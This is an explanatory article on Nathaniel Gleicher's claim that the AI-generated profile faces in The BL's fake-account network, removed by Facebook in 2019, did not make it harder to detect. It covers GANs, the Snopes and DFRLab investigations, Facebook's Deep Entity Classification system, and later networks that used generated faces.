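# Nathaniel Gleicher on AI-generated profile photos in fake-account networks

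## The BL network and its removal from Facebook in December 2019

On December 20, 2019, Facebook removed more than 900 accounts, pages and groups that promoted The BL ("The Beauty of Life"), a media outlet that supported President Donald Trump. Some of the accounts had profile photos of people who do not exist, generated by software known as a generative adversarial network, or GAN. The researchers who examined the photos knew of no earlier social media campaign that had used such faces on a large scale. Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of security policy, announced the removal and said that the faces had not made the network harder to detect.

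Gleicher trained as a computer scientist and a lawyer. According to his biography for the U.S. Congress, he taught programming, built and secured computer networks, prosecuted cybercrime at the Justice Department and served as Director for Cybersecurity Policy at the White House National Security Council. The Aspen Institute's profile *Nathaniel Gleicher* also lists him as a former head of cybersecurity strategy at Illumio, a security company. At Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, his job was to coordinate the security, policy and legal teams against election interference and covert influence campaigns. His work has since moved toward fighting scams. In March 2026, Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* gave his title as Global Head of Counter Fraud.

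Facebook removed the network for what it calls coordinated inauthentic behavior, or CIB. In 2019 the company applied the term to pages or people that work together to mislead others about their identity or activities. The fact-checking site Snopes cited this definition in *If Facebook Is Dealing with Deceptive ‘BL’ Network, It’s Not Working* (2019). By 2022 Meta had a narrower definition, which required that the effort aim to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal and that fake accounts be central to it. This version appears in PetaPixel's *Meta Sees Sharp Rise in AI-Generated Fake Profile Photos* (2022). The BL network fits both definitions, since fake accounts posing as Americans ran many of its political groups.

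The rule covers conduct, not opinions. On a press call in November 2019, Gleicher said that when Facebook removes people for deception, "we're not looking at, we're not reviewing, and we're not considering the content." An office in Vietnam would break the rule by posting pro-Trump memes, or even recipes, through a hundred invented Texans, while a real person in Texas may post the same material all day under their own name. Sarah Thompson, a misinformation researcher who investigated the network separately from Snopes, quoted Gleicher on why operators use such deception in *The Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior of TheBL network on Facebook*. They use it to hide the organization behind a campaign, to make that organization look more popular or trustworthy than it is, or to evade enforcement.

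### How a GAN makes a face

A GAN is a pair of neural networks, programs whose many internal numbers a training process adjusts until the output fits a collection of examples. One network, the generator, makes images. The other, the discriminator, estimates whether an image is a real photograph. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The generator takes a list of random numbers and turns it into a grid of pixels. In the first rounds the result looks like static.
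2. The discriminator takes a mixture of these images and real portraits, and gives each one a score between 0 and 1: the estimated probability that the image is real.
3. The training program compares the scores with the truth. It adjusts the discriminator to make the scores more accurate, and it adjusts the generator so that its next images will score higher.
4. The rounds repeat, ideally until the discriminator does little better than chance.

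Let D(x) be the discriminator's score for an image x, and G(z) the image that the generator makes from random numbers z. Training uses the average of log D(x) over real photos plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated ones. It adjusts the discriminator to increase this sum and the generator to decrease it, which is why the networks are called adversarial.

After training, the generator works alone and turns each new list of random numbers into a new face. A reverse image search, which looks for other places where a picture appears online, can expose a stolen or stock portrait by finding the original. This method doesn't work on a generated face because it wasn't copied from an existing photo.

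The faces had flaws, however. GAN portraits tend to have errors in manufactured objects that should be symmetrical, such as glasses and jewelry, according to DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025), and they often have incoherent backgrounds. The generator has learned which patterns of pixels tend to occur together, but it has no separate rule that the two arms of a pair of glasses should match.

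By the end of 2019, people could get an AI-generated face without training a GAN themselves. The chipmaker Nvidia had published the code for its face generator, StyleGAN, early that year, and a website called This Person Does Not Exist showed a new portrait each time a visitor reloaded the page. Several similar sites appeared within the year, according to a CNN story carried by the Texas television station KVIA, *Now fake Facebook accounts are using fake faces*. An operator who needed a few hundred faces could save them one at a time for free.

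### What Snopes found

The BL came to Snopes's attention in early October 2019, when Jordan Liles, an editor there, noticed that it claimed to operate from a house in rural New York while many of its Facebook administrators were abroad, especially in Vietnam. According to Snopes (2020), a few hours of searching that night led its staff to The Epoch Times, a newspaper founded in 2000 by followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government suppresses. Facebook had already barred The Epoch Times from buying advertisements in August 2019, after NBC News found that the newspaper was running pro-Trump ads under other accounts.

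The first Snopes investigation, in October, reported links between The BL and The Epoch Times in staff and infrastructure. Trung Vu, the chief executive of the company that owned The BL, had previously held the same post at Epoch Times Vietnam, and had registered at least one of The BL's servers to that organization. The company's other named director, John Nania, had been editor in chief of The Epoch Times' English edition from 2004 to 2015. Several of The BL's editors and hosts had worked for The Epoch Times, and a few still listed it as their employer. Snopes reported that The BL's pages and groups had a combined following of more than 28 million. The BL and The Epoch Times both denied any connection.

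The second investigation, Snopes' *How a Pro-Trump Network Is Building a Fake Empire on Facebook* (2019), came out on November 12 and examined the accounts themselves. By then Snopes had listed 315 fake profiles, which helped run 176 groups and pages with names such as "Support President Trump KAG 2020". The operators would create a group, fill it with fake members and pair it with official BL pages until real people joined. Members then saw mostly memes and links to The BL's website.

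The profiles were carelessly made. Some had apparently begun as ordinary Vietnamese accounts. The address of the "Robert Henry" profile, for example, still contained "duc.liem.77". Many photos came from Unsplash, a free stock photo site, and "James Roscoe" and "James Anderson" used the same man's picture. Three administrators of one Trump group used pictures of the actors Glenn Close, Helen Mirren and Julie Walters. Thompson, who documented about 275 profiles and judged some 25 of them to be connected to real staff, also traced photos to Unsplash. She noticed that operators would rename old profiles and change their photos, so she sometimes mistook an account already in her spreadsheet for a new one.

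Darren Linvill, a communications professor at Clemson University who studies online misinformation, called the network a "slipshod operation" but thought the sloppiness hardly mattered. The accounts existed to make The BL's content look popular, and they did not have to look convincing on close inspection to do that.

By December 13, when Snopes published its third investigation, 282 of the 315 profiles were gone. Snopes could not find out whether Facebook's staff or its automated systems had removed them. Snopes had also identified more than 400 new fake profiles with AI-generated faces.

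The network could replace its losses quickly because its groups survived. Facebook appeared to have removed only one of the 103 groups that Snopes had listed in November. The BL nearly always gave a real employee or an official page a role in running each group, so a purge of fake administrators still left someone in charge. On November 22, after one such purge, the BL commentator Matt Tullar was the only administrator left in "We Stand with President Trump KAG 2020!" Seven new administrator profiles appeared the next day, when only Tullar had the power to add them.

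In August 2020, Snopes reported that the photos had changed over those three months, from stolen pictures to obvious stock photos to computer-generated faces that a reverse image search could not trace. The order suggests that the operators were reacting to exposure, since Snopes and Thompson had both published the stock photos that revealed profiles as fake. Nobody at The BL has confirmed this, and Vu did not answer Snopes' questions about the company's conduct on Facebook.

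### The removal on December 20

A week after the third Snopes article, Facebook removed the whole network and banned The BL. Gleicher published the figures in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US*, alongside those for an unconnected network in the country of Georgia.

| Type | Number removed | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook accounts | 610 | not given |
| Facebook pages | 89 | about 55 million followers |
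| Facebook groups | 156 | about 381,500 members |
| Instagram accounts | 72 | about 92,000 followers |

CNN reported 90 groups, while Gleicher reported 156 in his announcement. Most news reports led with the figure of 55 million followers, but the vast majority of those followers were outside the United States, and Facebook did not say how many were real. The groups, which the fake American accounts had been set up to run, had well under one percent as many members.

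The removed accounts, including the authentic ones, spent less than $9.5 million in total on advertisements, in currencies from the US dollar to the Vietnamese dong. Snopes had earlier counted about half a million dollars in Facebook's public ad library, but only for a handful of The BL's branded pages.

Gleicher wrote that the people behind the network had used fake accounts to manage pages and groups, automate very frequent posting and send readers to outside websites. Facebook's systems had already removed many of these accounts automatically, which may explain some of the disappearances that Snopes saw in November. He said little about the photos, only that "some" of the accounts had AI-generated pictures and posed as Americans to join groups and post The BL's material there.

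Facebook shared its findings with Twitter and Google. The same day, Twitter suspended about 700 accounts that originated in Vietnam for spamming and using fake accounts. Twitter said its initial findings showed no link to a government.

Snopes felt slighted because it had sent Facebook its lists of fake profiles and received little response. Snopes (2019) reported that Facebook employees had opened nearly every one of its messages hundreds of times but had answered only once. Facebook said it had known of the network since July 2019 and had spent the following five months observing it. It credited "open source reporting" in its announcement, and Gleicher called Snopes' work "essential". The two accounts are compatible, because Facebook may well have been watching since July while people outside the company could see only that the groups stayed up until December.

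### Identifying the faces

Before the removal, Facebook gave part of the network's data to Graphika, a social media analysis company, and the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Their joint report, *#OperationFFS* (Nimmo, Eib and colleagues, 2019), takes its title from "Fake Face Swarm". It also covers signs in the accounts' behavior, such as profiles created minutes apart, but the faces drew most of the attention.

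The researchers identified the AI-generated photos by eye, looking for known GAN flaws such as glasses whose two sides differed, mismatched earrings and backgrounds that dissolved into shapes. The profile photo of "Alfonzo Macias", an administrator of one of the groups, had both lopsided glasses and a poorly defined background. Wired's *Facebook Removes Accounts With AI-Generated Profile Photos* (2019) reported that the team sent this photo to experts at the University of Naples Federico II, who judged with 99.9 percent certainty that a GAN had made it. That figure applies only to this photo and is not an error rate for the others. The researchers would also have had much less evidence for judging a portrait without glasses or earrings against a plain wall.

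The number of generated faces is unclear. In its summary of the joint report, DFRLab (2019) said that "dozens" of fake accounts used such pictures, while Wired reported that the researchers had found 18 images. Most likely, one figure counts accounts and the other counts pictures. The operators had already used a single stock photo on more than one profile, and if they did the same with generated faces, 18 pictures could have served dozens of accounts. Or 18 may be the number of photos that the researchers examined closely enough to identify as generated. In either case, Graphika and DFRLab had only a subset of the network, so neither figure is a total for the 610 accounts. Snopes' figure of more than 400 is much larger, but Snopes had gathered its profiles separately and described their photos as a group.

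Nimmo and colleagues could not tell whether the operators had taken the faces from a public website or run a generator themselves. They worried about how easily the operation had obtained so many, and called for research into detecting such pictures automatically and at scale.

### The dispute over Epoch Media Group, and The Lion

Facebook attributed the network to Epoch Media Group, the parent company of The Epoch Times, and to people in Vietnam working on its behalf. It did not explain exactly how it had made the connection. Stephen Gregory, publisher of The Epoch Times, replied that his company and The BL were unaffiliated. He said that a former employee had founded The BL and some other former employees worked there, but that it was a publication of Epoch Times Vietnam, which had left the group by October 2018. A Facebook spokesperson said The BL's executives had been active administrators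 on Epoch Media Group's pages as recently as that Friday morning, the day of the removal.

In early January 2020, Village News' *The Epoch Times responds to Facebook's false claims* (2020) carried a stronger denial from Gregory, who said that Epoch Media Group "has never been affiliated with BL". This is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement. The BL dates from around 2016. If it belonged to Epoch Times Vietnam, and Epoch Times Vietnam belonged to the group until 2018, then The BL was part of the group for about two years, unless the Vietnamese company acquired it only after the split. But former ties do not show that Epoch Media Group directed the fake accounts in 2019. Facebook's remark about the shared administrators is the most direct public evidence of a connection at that time, but outsiders cannot verify it.

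On August 6, 2020, Facebook removed another 303 accounts and 181 pages, along with some groups and Instagram profiles, and traced them to a digital outlet called Truthmedia. Facebook wrote only that this network had "some links" to the one it had removed in December. Snopes (2020) described Truthmedia as a company that The Epoch Times, The BL and others had employed and that had supplied them with fake online personas. If that is right, the two outlets shared a supplier of fake accounts, which would weaken the claim that they were completely separate but would not establish who gave the orders.

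The BL later returned to Facebook through a new website, The Lion. The December ban had blocked all links to The BL's own site, so on July 5, 2020, somebody registered The Lion and filled it with The BL's articles, minus the bylines. Snopes found that replacing "theliontimes" with "thebl" in an article's address usually led to the original. The internal ID numbers and timestamps also matched, even for articles older than The Lion. One article from The Lion's first days drew more than 93,000 interactions on Facebook, and much of its audience came from pro-Trump and conspiracy groups. Snopes asked Facebook about The Lion on August 4, and Facebook blocked its links the next day.

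## What Gleicher claimed, and the objections to it

Two news stories about the removal attribute different claims to Gleicher. In The New York Times' *Facebook Discovers Fakes That Show Evolution of Disinformation* (2019), he said the faces had not made the accounts harder to detect. In *Pro-Trump media outlet used artificial intelligence to create fake people, Facebook says*, Ben Collins reported for NBC News that Gleicher said the faces were more likely to get the operators caught. Both are the reporters' paraphrases, and Gleicher claims less in his direct quotes.

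| What Gleicher said | Reported by | Whose wording |
|---|---|---|
| This was "the first time we've seen a systemic use of this" | The New York Times | Gleicher's |
| The faces did not make the fakes harder for automated systems to detect, because the systems focus on patterns of behavior among accounts | The New York Times | The reporter's |
| "We detected these accounts because they were engaged in fake behavior" | Collins | Gleicher's |
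| Using generated profiles to look more real "doesn't actually help them" | Collins | Gleicher's, in the quoted part |
| The faces were more likely to get the operators caught than to mask their identities | Collins | The reporter's |
| The fake profiles were more likely to trip automatic sensors | Collins | The reporter's |

The quoted remark that the faces don't help fits both the weaker claim that they make no difference to detection and the stronger claim that they make the accounts easier to detect. The paraphrase about sensors is ambiguous too, since "the fake profiles" could mean the accounts, including their suspicious activity, or only the pictures. Gleicher may have made only the weaker claim, which NBC's summary then strengthened. Neither story quotes him closely enough to settle this.

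Gleicher's claim that this was a first applies only to what Facebook had seen. CNN's *How fake faces are being weaponized online* describes about 50 Twitter accounts that harassed activists in the summer of 2019, months before the BL removal. Two forensic experts examined around a dozen of the accounts' photos and found signs of a GAN in most of them.

Gleicher did worry about the technology. After a dataset of fake faces was released, he tweeted that such sets were critical for research but that it was "just as important that we think through the consequences as we build." CNN quoted the tweet in 2020 when discussing how bad actors could use publicly available tools. The BL may have used one. Good Morning America's *Facebook's latest takedown has a twist* reported that The BL's faces came from This Person Does Not Exist, although Nimmo and colleagues could not establish the source. The tweet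 is consistent with what Gleicher said about detection, because an account can do harm before a platform catches it.

### The argument from behavior

Gleicher's reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Facebook's automated systems detect fake accounts by their behavior and their connections to one another.
2. A new profile photo does not change an account's behavior or connections.
3. Therefore, a more convincing photo does not make a network harder for those systems to detect.

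The conclusion is limited to automated systems. It leaves open whether the photos fool users, journalists or Facebook's own investigators.

The BL network shows what kind of behavior is meant. DFRLab listed four signs in the accounts that it and Graphika examined:

- **Creation in batches.** The operators created some of the accounts only minutes apart.
- **Automated posting.** Some accounts used Postcron, a tool that kept up their rate of posting without anyone at the keyboard.
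- **A single source.** Many accounts shared almost nothing except The BL's posts, with a little material from The Epoch Times.
- **Fake administrators.** In some groups, every administrator was a fake account.

It is hard to think of an innocent reason why accounts created in one batch would all promote the same outlet and run the same groups, though each sign alone has innocent explanations. Many people join Facebook in the same minute, and a devoted reader may share one outlet all day. The operators could have replaced every photo overnight without changing this pattern. To hide it, they would have had to space out their registrations, post by hand and share other publishers' articles, which would have taken more work and defeated the purpose of a network built to promote The BL.

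The researchers found these signs in accounts that Facebook had already given them. The list therefore shows how behavior could expose such a network, but not how Facebook first noticed this one.

In *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?*, Schultz, then Facebook's vice president of analytics, wrote that the company checked for fake accounts at three stages. It blocked some registrations, for example by refusing connections from certain internet addresses. It removed other accounts at sign-up, often within minutes, because of signals such as suspicious email patterns. It presumed accounts that passed both checks were genuine until they showed signs of malicious activity or a user reported them. Schultz did not mention profile photos among the signals.

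### How Deep Entity Classification works

The best-documented example of this approach is Deep Entity Classification (DEC), a Facebook system that scores accounts for abuse. Facebook first described the system in October 2019, after using it for about two years (VentureBeat, 2019), and released more details in March 2020. There is no evidence that DEC caught The BL. Brad Shuttleworth, a Facebook product manager, told Fortune that the system was not designed to spot political disinformation campaigns. A separate team handled those, sometimes with its own machine learning algorithms.

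Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Entity Classification*, distinguish two kinds of information about an account. A direct feature belongs to the account itself, such as its stated age or country. A deep feature summarizes the things connected to it, such as the average age of its friends' accounts. DEC works as follows:

1. Starting from one account, the system collects linked items such as friends, groups, devices and internet addresses, and then the items linked to those. It samples at most 50 neighbors for any one feature to limit the computation.
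2. It looks up direct features of the linked items, for instance how many members a group has.
3. It condenses these into averages, percentiles and similar statistics, which gives more than 20,000 deep features per account.
4. A neural network reduces the deep features to a much shorter list of numbers. It learns to do this from tens of millions of accounts that simpler software has labeled, with some errors.
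5. A second model turns the short list into a score for abuse. It learns from about 240,000 accounts that human reviewers have labeled.

Suppose an operator registers thirty accounts from one internet address in an hour. The operator can give each account its own name, birthday and face. But the average age of the accounts registered from that address will still be close to zero, and that average is a deep feature of each of the thirty accounts.

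DEC does not use the direct features of the account it is judging, partly because attackers can easily change them. In one experiment at Facebook, a spam model learned to treat posting a link as the main sign of spam, and it then flagged almost everyone who posted links. A spammer who worked out the rule could avoid it by putting the link inside a picture, and could swap a profile photo just as easily.

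Xu and colleagues do, however, include photos among the linked items, and they give a photo's hash value as an example of a feature. A hash is a short code computed from a file, so two copies of one file have the same hash. An operator who puts the same stock portrait on two profiles could therefore leave a match, and using a newly generated face for each profile could remove that small clue. Xu and colleagues do not report how much the hashes matter among 20,000 other features.

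The test results support Gleicher's premise about connections. Xu and colleagues tried DEC on accounts that had already passed Facebook's early checks. With the threshold set so that 95 percent of flagged accounts were abusive, DEC found half of the abusive accounts. An older type of model, which used only each account's own behavior, could not reach 95 percent at any setting. The team also estimated that DEC lowered the share of abusive accounts on Facebook from 5.2 to 3.8 percent over one month.

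DEC missed half of the abusive accounts in the harder test, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it has little information to use when an account is inactive or has few connections.

### What the stronger claim needs

If a new photo leaves the network's behavior unchanged, the network should be as easy to find as before. It would become easier to find only if the generated photo were itself a warning sign. For that, Facebook's systems would have to recognize generated faces, and such faces would have to be more common on fake accounts than on real ones.

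AI-generated photos were plausibly more common on fake accounts than on real ones in 2019, when few ordinary users had a reason to put a nonexistent person on their profile. It is less clear whether Facebook could recognize them automatically. Gleicher described no such tool in the remarks either outlet quoted, and the paper on DEC describes no test of whether a face is real. The claim that Facebook could do this also fits poorly with the explanation he gave The New York Times. If the systems work from behavior, they should be no more likely to detect a generated face than any other picture.

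### Reverse image search and impersonation complaints

Critics of the weaker claim can point out that The BL benefited from the switch, because outsiders such as Thompson could no longer trace its new profile photos to Unsplash.

Most large platforms let people report accounts that use their pictures. CNN noted that trolls could avoid such reports by using generated faces, which belong to nobody.

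Gleicher would presumably reply that neither safeguard is part of Facebook's automated detection. That is true, but Facebook also relied on people outside the company. According to Snopes, he said on the November press call that Facebook was increasing transparency so that the public, researchers and journalists "can find and expose more bad behavior themselves." Generated faces take away one of their simplest methods for doing so.

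Despite the loss, Snopes identified more than 400 of the new profiles within about a month, though it already knew many of the groups. It had found these by following links from official BL pages, tracking administrators who ran several groups and checking Facebook's recommendations. These methods are also behavioral, and they work whatever the photo shows. Someone who came across only a single profile would have had much less evidence.

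Impersonation complaints were a weak safeguard even against stolen photos. A Russian troll group ran a Twitter account for "Jenna Abrams", an invented American conservative, using the photo of a real Russian woman. The account gained more than 70,000 followers, and the woman learned of it only when CNN contacted her in 2017.

Ivan Braun, who created a site that generates faces, suggested that there was also an automated safeguard. He told Good Morning America that using a picture copied from Google Images could "get your account blocked immediately", and that generated photos were "a little different". If he was right, generated faces did help fake accounts evade Facebook's own systems. But Braun did not work for Facebook, and any automatic check for copied images must have missed many of The BL's stock and celebrity photos.

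### How a photo can affect behavior

The premise that a photo does not change behavior holds for the account's own actions, but less clearly for other people's reactions, which Facebook also records. A convincing face might lead more strangers to accept a friend request or fewer to report the account. Xu and colleagues write that large numbers of rejected friend requests help conventional systems detect fakes, and that user reports supply some of the labels from which DEC learns. A better photo could therefore weaken the behavioral evidence.

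For The BL this effect was probably small. The operators had previously used stock photographs of real people, so a generated face would hardly have looked more real to a stranger. The effect would probably be larger for an operator who had previously used cartoons or blank profiles.

### Replacements and removals

Snopes' strongest evidence against Facebook's enforcement was that The BL replaced its fake profiles faster than they disappeared. The old profiles had stock or stolen photos and the new ones had generated faces, so at first sight the generated faces seem to have worked.

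But the two sets of accounts are not comparable. Most of the older profiles were created between June and October, so they had been active for weeks or months, and Snopes had published a list of them and sent it to Facebook. The new ones were at most a month old. Under the procedure Schultz described, a new account that passes the sign-up checks has some time before its behavior counts against it, whatever its photo.

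The replacements do show that detecting fake accounts does not by itself stop a network. The groups survived the purges, and their remaining administrators could appoint new fakes. But Gleicher's claim was only about detection, so he could be right about the photos even if Facebook was becoming less able to stop the operators.

### The dispute over delay and credit

Snopes also complained that Facebook had largely ignored its warnings, acted slowly and then taken the credit. In the NPR interview *Snopes, Facebook And Fake Accounts* (WYSO, 2019), Vinny Green, Snopes' vice president of operations, called the five-month wait "really concerning" with an election approaching. According to Snopes, Facebook gave advance notice of the removal to several outlets that had not covered The BL before, but not to Snopes, even though the study Facebook commissioned relied heavily on Snopes' reporting.

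Gleicher told Collins that every piece of open source reporting was valuable, but said, "We've got to take the time to find the whole network." He told The New York Times that the investigation began in July and sped up in the fall, when the network started posting more aggressively.

There is a good case for waiting, because removing only some of the accounts warns the operators and leaves them with the rest, and The BL had shown that it could refill a group quickly. But the network kept growing in the meantime. The eventual removal may also have been incomplete, because Facebook removed more linked accounts in August 2020, although some of these could have been new. Snopes was not neutral either, having left Facebook's fact-checking program in February 2019 over what Green described as a difference in values.

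The July date matters more for Gleicher's claim than for the argument about credit. The generated faces Snopes described were on profiles that had appeared since its November article. If this timing holds for the whole network, Facebook was investigating The BL before the operators used many generated faces. The case then shows that changing photos did not let the network escape an investigation already under way. It is much weaker evidence about whether Facebook would have noticed a network that had used generated faces from the start.

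Facebook could have helped answer this with its data on individual accounts. It said in a statement carried by KVIA that its own systems had proactively identified many of the fakes. It did not say how many of those had generated faces, or whether the ones that did had lasted longer than the others.

### Networks that nobody found

The hardest objection to answer is that Gleicher's evidence covered only networks Facebook had detected. If generated faces helped another operation stay hidden, his evidence would not include it. The same limit applies to later figures, such as Meta's statement that more than two-thirds of the influence operations it removed in 2022 used generated faces (Bond, 2022, *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations*).

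Facebook's usual statistics do not fill the gap. Schultz wrote that, of the fake accounts the company removed, it found over 99 percent before any user reported them. That percentage excludes fake accounts that nobody found. The total also includes many easy cases, because a single spammer who tries to register a million accounts from one address can dominate the count.

Random sampling is better, because it can turn up accounts that the automated systems missed. The DEC study's 3.8 percent figure comes from human reviewers who checked 20,000 randomly chosen accounts a day. Among more than two billion users, that is over 75 million abusive accounts, though the category includes spammers, scammers and hijacked profiles. However, sampling is a poor way to find a particular network. A daily sample of 20,000 from two billion users would include one of The BL's 610 accounts about once every five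 months, and the reviewer would see only one odd profile, with no list of the network's other accounts.

Snopes cited a December 2019 study by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, in which researchers bought fake profiles on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube to see what would happen to them. According to Snopes, 95 percent were still live three weeks later. That seriously challenges the idea that behavioral detection catches most fakes quickly, but the figure combines four platforms and does not compare types of photo. Testing Gleicher's claim directly would require running matched accounts that behaved identically, half with stock portraits and half with generated faces, and comparing how long each half lasted, but Gleicher cited no such experiment.

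### What the outside researchers thought

The researchers who studied the network for Facebook differed in emphasis. Ben Nimmo, then Graphika's director of investigations, largely agreed with Gleicher. He told The New York Times that AI-generated profile photos needed more research but that "it takes a lot more to hide a fake network" than such photos. In the same article, Graham Brookie, the director of DFRLab, said the network showed "an eerie, tech-enabled future of disinformation."

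Brookie and Nimmo could both be right, because Brookie was talking about where the technology might lead and Nimmo about whether it had hidden this network. Their teams' joint report reflects both views, documenting the behavior that gave the accounts away and calling for tools to detect generated faces automatically. A platform with such a tool could count the face itself as evidence against an account. The stronger claim depends on that premise, which was missing in 2019.

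## Later networks with generated faces, from 2020 onward

Generated faces soon stopped being unusual. In September 2020, nine months after Facebook removed The BL's network, Ben Nimmo of Graphika said that "it feels like every operation we analyse tries this at least once." Stanford Internet Observatory's *Reply-Guys Go Hunting* (2020) quoted him in an analysis of one such operation.

Several later networks were harder tests of Gleicher's argument than The BL. The BL's operators ran hundreds of similar accounts that all promoted one outlet. Some later operators instead created a few elaborate characters or paid real people to post, so their networks showed less of the behavior that had exposed The BL.

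| Network | Announced | Facebook accounts | Generated faces reported | What started the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PeaceData | September 2020 | 13 | 6, not all on Facebook | A tip from the FBI |
| China-based network | September 2020 | 155 | about 12 | Facebook's own inquiry in the region |
| Rally Forge | October 2020 | 202 | dozens | A Washington Post article |
| Argentine network | December 2020 | 663 | hundreds, including Instagram | An open-source researcher's findings |
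| Ukraine network | February 2022 | 27 | no figure | Not disclosed |

Outsiders prompted three of the four investigations in 2020. In those three cases, Facebook's automated systems had already disabled some of the accounts, but the company uncovered the whole network only after a tip or a published report. Facebook did not say that the generated faces had drawn its attention in any of the five cases.

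### PeaceData

On September 1, 2020, Facebook announced that it had removed 13 accounts and two pages that promoted PeaceData, a website posing as an independent left-wing news outlet. The company linked them to people associated with past activity by the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll group that had interfered in the 2016 US election.

In *IRA Again*, Nimmo, François and colleagues (2020) examined the portraits of six members of an editorial staff the operators had invented, and concluded with high confidence that a GAN had made all six portraits. The researchers had not seen IRA-linked accounts use such pictures before.

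These characters recruited real freelance writers, who did not know whom they were working for. One job advertisement offered $75, according to CNN's *After FBI tip, Facebook says it uncovered Russian meddling in US election*. Between February and August the site published more than 500 articles in English and 200 in Arabic, some original and some copied. Hiring native or fluent writers helped the operators avoid language errors that might have exposed them, but it also left outsiders who could describe their dealings with the site.

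A network of 13 accounts provides little evidence for behavioral detection. "Jake Sullivan", the supposed English-language editor-in-chief, had two Facebook friends, one of them another invented editor. Still, there were clues, such as the Arabic page collecting 31 likes in its first five days before a single post received more than 9,600. Nimmo and colleagues concluded that using generated pictures "does little to mask other behavioral clues", which is close to what Gleicher had argued. But the investigation began with a tip rather than those clues. Gleicher told CNN that the FBI had alerted Facebook to the site in July, and Facebook's *August 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) said the tip concerned activity outside its platform.

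About 14,000 accounts followed the two pages, but only just over 200 followed the English one. Gleicher told CNN that the Russians were aggressively looking for a way to have an impact and said "they are failing". In NPR's *Facebook And Twitter Remove Russia-Backed Accounts Targeting Left-Leaning Voters* (2020), he said they were "trying harder and harder to hide who they are". Both remarks are about the operation as a whole. Facebook's report said the photos were probably AI-generated, and only Graphika assessed whether they helped.

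### The China-based network

Three weeks later Facebook removed 155 accounts, 11 pages, nine groups and six Instagram accounts, which it traced to individuals in China's Fujian province. They posted mostly about the South China Sea and Philippine politics, and a little about the US election. According to Jiji Press' *Facebook says fake accounts from China aimed at US politics* (2020), Gleicher said it was the first such China-based campaign Facebook had seen targeting US politics.

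Facebook's *September 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) mentioned that the operators used VPNs, which conceal a user's location, but it was Graphika's analysts who suspected that 12 of the profile pictures were generated. Other accounts used photos stolen from real people. The Next Web's *Facebook removes Chinese network of fake accounts that used AI-generated faces* (2020) reported that the operators had apparently cropped some of the pictures or added stickers to disguise them, which would mean they already knew that people could recognize generated faces.

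The network had started in late 2016, before free face generators were available, so generated faces cannot explain most of its long survival. They also did little to help its fake American personas attract an audience. Two pages about the Philippines had around 57,000 and 40,000 followers, but a group supporting the presidential candidate Pete Buttigieg had only two members, both run by the operation.

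In *Operation Naval Gazing*, Nimmo, Eib and Ronzaud (2020) found that the operators created accounts in small batches over a few days, and that accounts in a batch often had similar claimed locations or profile pictures. This complicates Gleicher's distinction between photos and behavior. Although one generated portrait proves little, giving every new account the same kind of portrait creates a pattern in the operator's behavior.

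### Rally Forge

In October 2020 Facebook banned Rally Forge, an Arizona marketing firm. Gleicher (2020) wrote in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* that the firm had worked for Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organization, and Inclusive Conservation Group, which promotes hunting. Facebook removed 202 accounts, 54 pages and 76 Instagram accounts. About 372,500 accounts followed the pages, and the network, including its authentic accounts, had spent about $1.15 million on advertisements.

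The fake accounts mostly left comments on news articles and other people's posts. A Washington Post story carried by the Anchorage Daily News reported that the campaign paid teenagers to post from invented personas as well as from their own accounts. Turning Point Action, the affiliate that paid for the campaign, rejected the comparison with a troll farm and called the effort "sincere political activism". Facebook investigated after the Post exposed the operation in September.

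Gleicher mentioned stock photos in his announcement, while the Stanford Internet Observatory, using data from Facebook, reported dozens of personas with AI-generated portraits. The first of these personas appeared on Facebook on June 11, 2020, and on Twitter and Instagram within the next four days. The firm's first fake accounts had appeared about two years earlier.

The Stanford team traced several of these faces by reverse image search. The operators had taken them from generated.photos, a site that offers ready-made artificial faces and keeps copies online. The portrait of "Ricky Lee", for instance, was identical to one on the site. A reverse image search can therefore find a generated face if someone has published the same image elsewhere.

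The firm's election campaigning largely stopped after 2018 and resumed in June 2020, partly through what Facebook called "thinly veiled personas", accounts whose names differed slightly from those of the people running them. Gleicher thought the firm had turned to these because Facebook's automated systems had caught most of its fakes. He told the Post that better detection forced operators to "work harder", sometimes in ways that exposed them. He was talking about the names, but the new generated faces appeared in the same month, so the firm evidently did not rely on the faces alone.

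### The Argentine network

The network that Facebook removed on December 22, 2020 was the most like The BL's. Its 663 Facebook accounts and 388 Instagram profiles posed as residents of Buenos Aires and promoted Sergio Berni, the province's security minister. DFRLab's *Facebook removes inauthentic assets using AI-generated faces in Argentina* reported that hundreds of these accounts had generated faces, whereas DFRLab had counted only dozens in The BL's network.

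The accounts existed mainly to make posts look popular. They liked and shared the same posts from Berni's page at the same time, and on some days about 50 of them posted or updated their profiles. The operators also posted about hobbies, animals and cooking to make the accounts seem more authentic. DFRLab could not determine who ran them.

Facebook found the network after reading an open-source researcher's findings about a small part of it, and the security company FireEye contributed further findings. The generated faces had evidently not prevented outside researchers from detecting the network. Gleicher is not quoted on the case. Facebook said the photos helped create "elaborate fictitious personas", and DFRLab added that they could have made the accounts harder for ordinary users to recognize as fake.

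A year later, Meta's *December 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* described eight Facebook and 126 Instagram accounts that people in Iran used to pose as locals in England and Scotland. Some of the accounts probably had generated faces too.

### The network aimed at Ukraine, February 2022

On February 27, 2022, three days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Meta announced that it had uncovered and removed a network aimed at Ukrainians. In the announcement, *Updates on Our Security Work in Ukraine* (2022), Gleicher and David Agranovich, the company's director of threat disruption, put the network at about 40 accounts, pages and groups. Meta later gave an exact count of 27 Facebook accounts, two pages, three groups and four Instagram accounts, according to The Record's *Meta said it disrupted a network of fake accounts targeting Ukrainians*.

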